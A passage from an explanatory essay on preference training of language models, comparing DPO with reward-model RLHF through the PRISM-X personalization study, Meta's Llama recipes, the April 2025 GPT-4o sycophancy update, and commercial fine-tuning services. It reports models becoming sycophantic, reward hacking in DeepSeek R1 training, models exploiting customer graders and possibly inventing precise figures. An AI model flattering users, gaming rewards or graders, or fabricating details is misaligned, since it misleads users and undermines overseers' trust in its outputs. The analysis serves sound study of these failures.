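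A separate reward model is more useful for correcting a known problem. If the labels identify groups, the developer can train a reward model for each group and set explicit weights for them, as for different goals. In a related experiment, Movva and colleagues adapted a simple preference predictor to each annotator's taste for paragraphs or lists and kept everything else the same for everyone. With up to 16 conversations per person, this improved a standard measure of accuracy by as much as 1.1 percent. The gain is small, but the method lets a developer personalize style without personalizing politics.

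Sharma and colleagues corrected a reward model without collecting new labels. They took the preference model used to train Claude 2 and placed each answer it scored in a dialogue where the user explicitly asks for the truth. Choosing the highest-scoring of many sampled answers produced more truthful answers with this change than without it. A developer using plain DPO has no separate scorer to modify, but could use a preference model modified this way to relabel the pairs.

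Direct methods can also account for differences between raters. Expectation-maximization DPO, which Raheja and Pochhi mention, treats the raters as a mixture of types. Personalized DPO (P-DPO) models each individual by placing ten learned vectors in front of the user's prompt, where they act like extra words. Each user's vectors are a weighted mix of patterns shared by all users, so the model can learn from similar people when one person has given few ratings. The training loss combines two DPO losses, one using the individual's vectors and one using generic vectors that also serve new users.

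In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned two years later to test P-DPO. Without knowing which was which, they talked to four models: Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM choices, a P-DPO version personalized using each participant's own earlier choices, and a Llama model with a description of the user in its prompt. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the DPO model 4.3 points and the P-DPO model 5.8 points above the original Llama model. They rated the model with the description 3.6 points below the original, largely because its answers were shorter.

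Individual training therefore added only about 1.5 points over pooled training. This could mean that most people want much the same things, or that the training data contained little about how these people differ. The second explanation is plausible because Zhang and colleagues found the PRISM answers too similar to teach differences in values.

Fine-tuning on PRISM also made the models more sycophantic, by half a point on a ten-point scale. Participants rated more sycophantic answers higher, even after allowing for length. Both models were fine-tuned with direct methods, so sycophancy can develop without a separate reward model. Kirk and colleagues did not train a model with RLHF, so their results don't show whether a reward model would have increased or reduced the effect.

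### Raters who misreport to get their way

The raters in these examples choose honestly, but real raters may misreport their preferences, not to cause harm like the malicious suppliers in poisoning experiments, but to make the model suit them better. In the example with three answers, honest voting makes the policy give B, although 60 of the 100 people prefer A. If slightly more than 20 of those 60 claim to prefer C to B, while still voting honestly between A and B, B's average share of wins falls below 60 percent and the policy gives A instead. The tactic works equally well against a reward model and against DPO, because both rank answers by their average share of wins.

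Asking people how strongly they feel would restore the information that votes leave out, but it would also give them a reason to exaggerate. In the example with two answers, B wins by 1.4 points if everyone reports honestly. If the majority reports an advantage of 10 points for A instead of 1, A wins by 4. Loss functions that use graded preferences, such as DPO with an offset, depend on raters not exaggerating.

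*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method *strategyproof* if it removes this incentive, meaning that no rater can get a better policy for themselves by labelling as though they had different preferences, whatever the other raters do. A weaker version allows a small gain from lying, of at most $\varepsilon$. The paper judges policies by their average value to the raters, assuming that the raters represent the wider population. Ordinary RLHF and DPO are not strategyproof when one rater's vote can decide the winner. In the three-answer example, if 20 people already misreport, A and B are tied, and one more false vote from the majority makes A win.

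### How much control people feel they have

People's sense of control over a model can differ from their actual influence on it. After the conversations in PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate six ways of personalizing a model for usefulness, comfort, and the autonomy they gave. Methods that rely on what people deliberately tell the system, such as ratings of answers, scored 74 out of 100 on average. Methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or psychological traits averaged 52.5. Participants rated these inference methods somewhat higher for usefulness than for autonomy or comfort, so they saw a benefit in being understood without being asked but felt less in control.

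These ratings favor training on explicit preferences, which RLHF and DPO both do. They don't distinguish between the two, because the survey asked about sources of information and the experiment didn't include a model trained with a separate reward model. Participants also judged the methods in general, without a chance to correct a model and see whether it changed as they intended. A direct comparison would have the same people use each method to steer the same model toward a goal they chose, then compare how much control they felt they had with how much closer the model came to that goal.

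## Who controls the model's behaviour in deployed systems

In a commercial product, the company that collects people's preferences decides whose to use and how much weight to give them. Few companies have described those decisions in detail. Meta did for two generations of its Llama models, and it switched from reinforcement learning to DPO between them.

### From two reward models to DPO at Meta

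For Llama 2, released in 2023, Meta's annotators made more than a million comparisons, some about helpfulness and others about safety. Meta trained a separate reward model for each goal because, according to its paper, the two sometimes conflict, which makes it hard for one model to do well on both. Meta then used a fixed rule to choose between the two scores for each answer. It used the safety score if it had marked the prompt as likely to draw unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness score.

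Suppose one answer to an unmarked prompt scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, and another scores 0.3 and 0.6. An average with equal weights would score the first answer higher, at 0.5 to 0.45. Meta's rule gives the first answer 0.1 and the second 0.3, because helpfulness can't make up for a safety score under the threshold. Meta could change the threshold without collecting new labels, and could test the change on existing answers before training another policy. A threshold of 0.15 caught 55 percent of the unsafe answers in Meta's own test set, and 89 percent of the answers it caught were unsafe.

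Meta gave up both PPO and this rule for Llama 3 in 2024, but it kept a reward model. In each of six training rounds, Meta generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt with the latest model, selected the best using the reward model, and trained the next model to imitate it through supervised learning. Meta then applied DPO to the annotators' most recent preference pairs, with $\beta$ at 0.1 and an extra loss term that kept the preferred answers from becoming less likely. Meta reported that DPO took less compute than PPO on large models and worked better, especially for following instructions.

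With no safety score to put into a rule, Meta balanced safety and helpfulness through the training data. It mixed dangerous prompts with *borderline* ones, which look risky but deserve an answer, and experimented with the proportions. Meta could still control this trade-off, but it had to train on each new mixture to see its effect. The two papers don't show which method works better, because Llama 3 also started from a stronger model and much else had changed.

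Llama 3's annotators were also no longer limited to the answers on offer. They could edit the answer they preferred, and Meta ranked the edited version above both originals. They marked how much better the preferred answer was, and Meta discarded pairs in which the two answers were close, so slight preferences had no influence. This partly solves the problem of many slight preferences outweighing fewer strong ones, but only when the same annotators hold both kinds, since Meta did not compare the strength of preferences between annotators.

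### DPO as one stage among several

In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that DPO appeared while many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF with open models. It took them until about autumn 2023 to find the right data and settings. Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 then set off a wave of DPO research, which Lambert compares to the excitement about reinforcement learning in 2025.

Open developers now commonly use both DPO and reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and code along with its models, settled on three stages for Tülu 3 at the end of 2024: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*. In the last stage, the policy earns a reward if a program finds its answer correct, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem. OLMo 2 followed the same order in 2025. Late that year, Olmo 3 did the same, with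 a language model as the judge for open-ended chat, where no program can check the answer.

Human raters have little part in this recipe. GPT-4o chose the preferred answers for Tülu 3, and many of Olmo 3's preference pairs rest on the assumption that a large model's answers are better than a small one's. The developers steer the model by choosing the prompts, the checks, and the models that generate and judge answers. In the Olmo 3 report, further supervised training on the large model's answers made the policy worse, while DPO on the same answers, paired with the small model's, improved it and made it a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

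Meta moved DPO to the end of training for Llama 4. Its April 2025 announcement describes light supervised training, then online reinforcement learning, then a light round of DPO to correct remaining problems with answer quality. According to Meta, too much supervised training or DPO at the beginning restricts exploration during reinforcement learning.

Some developers still train reward models on preferences. DeepSeek used them to score helpfulness and harmlessness in the final stage of training R1, its January 2025 reasoning model. It used them only for the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training on their scores led to reward hacking. DPO has thus become a low-compute way to adjust a model before or after reinforcement learning, and leading open developers rarely use it for all of their preference training.

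### What closed laboratories do not disclose

In 2022, OpenAI published how many raters it used for InstructGPT, how it selected them, how much they agreed and what loss it trained with. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, the company withheld details of the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. Closed laboratories have mostly followed that practice since.

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution set out how the two companies want their models to behave. But for their current models, neither company publishes how many preference pairs it uses, who makes them, how often the raters disagree, which loss it trains with, or how it weighs one goal against another. Outsiders generally can't tell whether a company used DPO to train a given closed model. They know about the influence of ordinary users largely from one case in which training went wrong.

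### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

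OpenAI trains these models with supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. Several reward signals measure whether the model's answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the Model Spec, and whether users like them. OpenAI acknowledges that the choice of signals and their weights shape the model's behavior.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT answers. It also changed how the model used fresher data and *memory*, the feature that carries information about a user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The votes probably increased sycophancy further, since users, like paid raters, sometimes favor an agreeable answer. OpenAI had seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that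 it did so broadly.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter explanation published a few days earlier, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It described votes as a regular part of how OpenAI teaches models to apply the Model Spec, while the later account describes the vote-based reward as an addition. These can both be true if OpenAI had already used votes in some other way. Neither account reports the weight of the new signal, the number of votes behind it, or a test that removes only the votes, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the shift the votes caused.

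OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. To see how this can happen, suppose that a frank answer earns 1 point more total reward than a flattering one, both start out equally likely, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Three changes to training each reduce the frank answer's lead by 0.4 points.

| Changes in place | Lead of the frank answer | How often the best policy gives it |
|---|---|---|
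| One | 0.6 | 99.8% |
| Two | 0.2 | 88% |
| Three | −0.2 | 12% |

A test of any single change would find almost no flattery, although each has used up part of the margin.

### What the tests missed

Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations of the model's abilities and behavior, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI did not measure sycophancy in the evaluations it used to decide whether a model could launch, even though its Model Spec discourages sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it.

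That A/B test could hardly have revealed the problem. OpenAI lists votes, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among the measures it takes from A/B tests, so users' votes influenced both the training and the decision to launch. If training had taught the model to win approval, a test that measures approval would have shown an improvement.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the numbers rather than their impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

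By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI did not have to retrain anything, and having an earlier model to return to mattered more for a fast correction than any choice between training methods.

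OpenAI then promised to treat problems of behaviour and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It planned to let volunteers comment on a model before release. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which would change what their feedback measures but leave OpenAI in charge of that choice.

### Influence that users did not intend

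A person who gave a thumbs-up to a comforting answer was rating one answer in one conversation. Nobody had asked whether ChatGPT should comfort everyone else in the same way. The votes affected the model because OpenAI collected them, turned them into a reward and decided how much weight to give it relative to the other rewards. Unlike the attackers in the poisoning experiments, the millions of users gave honest preferences and had no plan to change the model, yet it changed in a way that OpenAI says it did not intend either.

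Users had a second, deliberate kind of influence through their complaints, and OpenAI thanked the people who had spoken up. But complaints helped only after the update had reached everyone, and only because OpenAI chose to respond. Users could not see or lower the weight of their votes, or withdraw votes they had already cast.

### Whether direct training on the votes would have helped

OpenAI could have left out the reward signal and trained on the votes directly. Users vote on single answers, so it would have had to pair liked answers with disliked ones for DPO, or use KTO instead. In either case, agreeable answers would have been somewhat more likely to be labelled as preferred, and the policy would have learned from those labels.

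With DPO, OpenAI would still have had to decide how much the votes should count, because the share of pairs that come from users has much the same effect as the weight on a reward signal. Suppose that paid raters prefer the frank answer in 60 percent of their pairs, that users prefer the flattering one in 90 percent of theirs, and that $\beta$ is again 0.1. If users supply 10 percent of the pairs, 55 percent of all pairs favor the frank answer, and the best policy gives it 88 percent of the time. The frank answer loses its majority once users supply more than 20 percent of the pairs. If they supply 30 percent, only 45 percent of all pairs favor the frank answer, and the best policy gives it 12 percent of the time.

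DPO might have produced a milder version of the same problem, though no published experiment has tested this on ChatGPT's votes. DPO trains on answers that already exist, whereas reinforcement learning can produce answers more flattering than any that users voted for, as long as the reward signal scores them highly. But offline training can also go too far, as Tang and colleagues found, and the direct methods in *PRISM-X* made models more sycophantic without a separate reward model.

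With a separate reward signal, OpenAI's staff could also have compared the scores it gave to frank and flattering answers to the same questions before training the policy. OpenAI does not say whether anyone did. OpenAI clearly lacked one safeguard, a test for sycophancy before launch, which would have worked with or without a reward model.

### Training on a customer's own pairs

Companies that build products on someone else's model have had more direct ways to set its behaviour. OpenAI and Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, have offered DPO as a service. The customer uploads preference pairs, and the provider trains a private version of the model. Microsoft extended its service to the GPT-4.1 family in mid-2025 and suggested using it to match a customer's style, preferences or safety requirements.

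The customer's preference pairs specify the goal, and $\beta$ controls how far training moves the model. According to OpenAI's guide to DPO, customers can choose a $\beta$ between 0 and 2 or leave the choice to the platform, which is the default. The guide recommends supervised training on some of the preferred answers first, and Xu and colleagues got an improvement from a similar step. The service accepts only text, and the two answers must be the last message in a single-turn conversation, so customers can't use the pairs to express preferences about how the model behaves over a long exchange.

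The sample pair in the guide shows another ambiguity in preference pairs. A user asks how cold San Francisco is today. The rejected answer is only that it isn't particularly cold, while the preferred one includes morning clouds and a high and a low in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. The customer presumably wants more detail, but the example gives the model no tools, so it can't look up the weather. Because the label doesn't distinguish giving more detail from inventing it, a model trained on many such pairs could learn to invent precise figures.

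### Training against a customer's grader

In *reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies prompts and a *grader*, which takes the place of a reward model. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, a grader can compare text with a known answer, run a program, or get a score from another language model. Customers can combine several graders in a formula.

In OpenAI's worked example, a model answers questions about an invented company's security policy. Each answer contains a verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and an explanation. One grader gives the verdict 1 point if it is correct and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o scores the explanation from 0 to 1 against written criteria. The total score is the average of the two.

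As with rubrics that add up points, a perfect explanation can partly make up for a wrong verdict. A customer who considers both essential can multiply the two scores, which gives 0 if either is 0. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists multiplication, minimum and maximum among the operations customers can use. Customers can therefore set a requirement that other strengths can't outweigh, much as Meta did with its safety threshold. Preference pairs have no equivalent, because the customer can only add examples and hope that the model learns the rule.

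OpenAI presents DPO as a way to teach more subjective preferences, but advises customers to use reinforcement fine-tuning only for tasks on which qualified experts, working separately, would reach the same answer. The model must also sometimes succeed at the task before training starts, because a grader can't reward an answer that the model never writes. Rando and Tramèr found the same limit when they tried to change a policy's behaviour with a corrupted reward model.

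Customers who train with a grader have less control over how far the model moves from its starting point. Microsoft's list of settings specific to reinforcement fine-tuning has no equivalent of $\beta$, though customers can stop a job early and test a saved version. Microsoft and OpenAI both warn that the model may learn to exploit the grader. OpenAI's platform keeps the three versions with the highest average score on the customer's validation prompts, but these may be the versions that exploit the grader most, so the customer still has to read the answers.

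### Limits that the provider keeps

Customers of either service start from a model that the provider has already trained on other people's preferences. DPO uses that model as its reference model, so a high $\beta$ preserves the provider's choices, which the customer can't see.

OpenAI screens the data for reinforcement fine-tuning before training. After either kind of job, it tests the finished model in 13 categories, such as hate, violence, propaganda, and instructions for self-harm or crimes. OpenAI sets the pass mark for each category and blocks a model that fails too often. The customer learns which categories the model failed and can change the data and try again. No category covers flattery or agreement with users who are mistaken, so a customer could probably train a model as sycophantic as the withdrawn GPT-4o without failing a check.

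Providers limit the graders too. Microsoft lets customers use two of OpenAI's models as judges. A grader written as a program can't access the internet or run for more than two minutes. Microsoft has also tested graders that call a customer's own server, but only with selected customers. Such a grader could use a reward model trained on choices made by the customer's raters, which would be ordinary RLHF on a rented model.

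The provider also set the terms of access. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates* announced that organizations the company had verified could use reinforcement fine-tuning on o4-mini, a reasoning model. OpenAI halved the price for customers who shared their datasets, which it said could help improve its future models. Customers who accepted might therefore influence models that other people use, without knowing how much their data would affect them.

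### What customers can still buy in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform in stages, according to the company's *Deprecations* page. Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and those that had not recently used a fine-tuned model lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start fine-tuning jobs until January 6, 2027. A fine-tuned model stops working when OpenAI retires the model it is based on. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down on January 14, so a customer who trains one of them with DPO on January 6 can use it for about a week.

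Reinforcement fine-tuning on OpenAI's platform works only with o4-mini, which OpenAI is scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. If OpenAI keeps to that date, reinforcement fine-tuning will end there more than ten weeks before the general deadline. Microsoft plans to keep the same models available for longer, at least to customers who already use them.

| Provider | Training on preference pairs | Training against a grader |
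|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | o4-mini only, until its scheduled shutdown on October 23, 2026 |
| Microsoft, existing customers | GPT-4.1 family, until at least April 14, 2027 | o4-mini, until at least April 16, 2027 |
| Microsoft, new customers | GPT-4.1 family, until October 14, 2026 | o4-mini, until October 16, 2026 |
| Microsoft, by invitation | – | GPT-5 |
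| Amazon Web Services | Offered | Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B |

*Availability according to the providers' documentation and retirement schedules.*

Microsoft's service for GPT-5, previously invitation-only, became generally available to approved customers in May 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Much of what other companies sell uses *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download. Amazon extended its service to OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen models (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs*, 2026). In August, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed one model from each of these families, along with Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. AWS's *DPO* describes a service on Amazon SageMaker for training on preference pairs, and Together AI, which hosts open models, had a similar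 one in June.

Customers who leave OpenAI lose the trained model but can keep the preference pairs or graders they used to train it. Preference pairs are plain text and work with any model the customer can train with DPO, though pairs written by the old model may suit a new one less well. Graders that compare text or run a program are also easy to move. A grader that uses GPT-4o to score outputs is less portable, since another model may apply the same criteria differently. With an open-weight model, a company can train with preference pairs or graders on its own machines, where no provider can block the result or retire the model.
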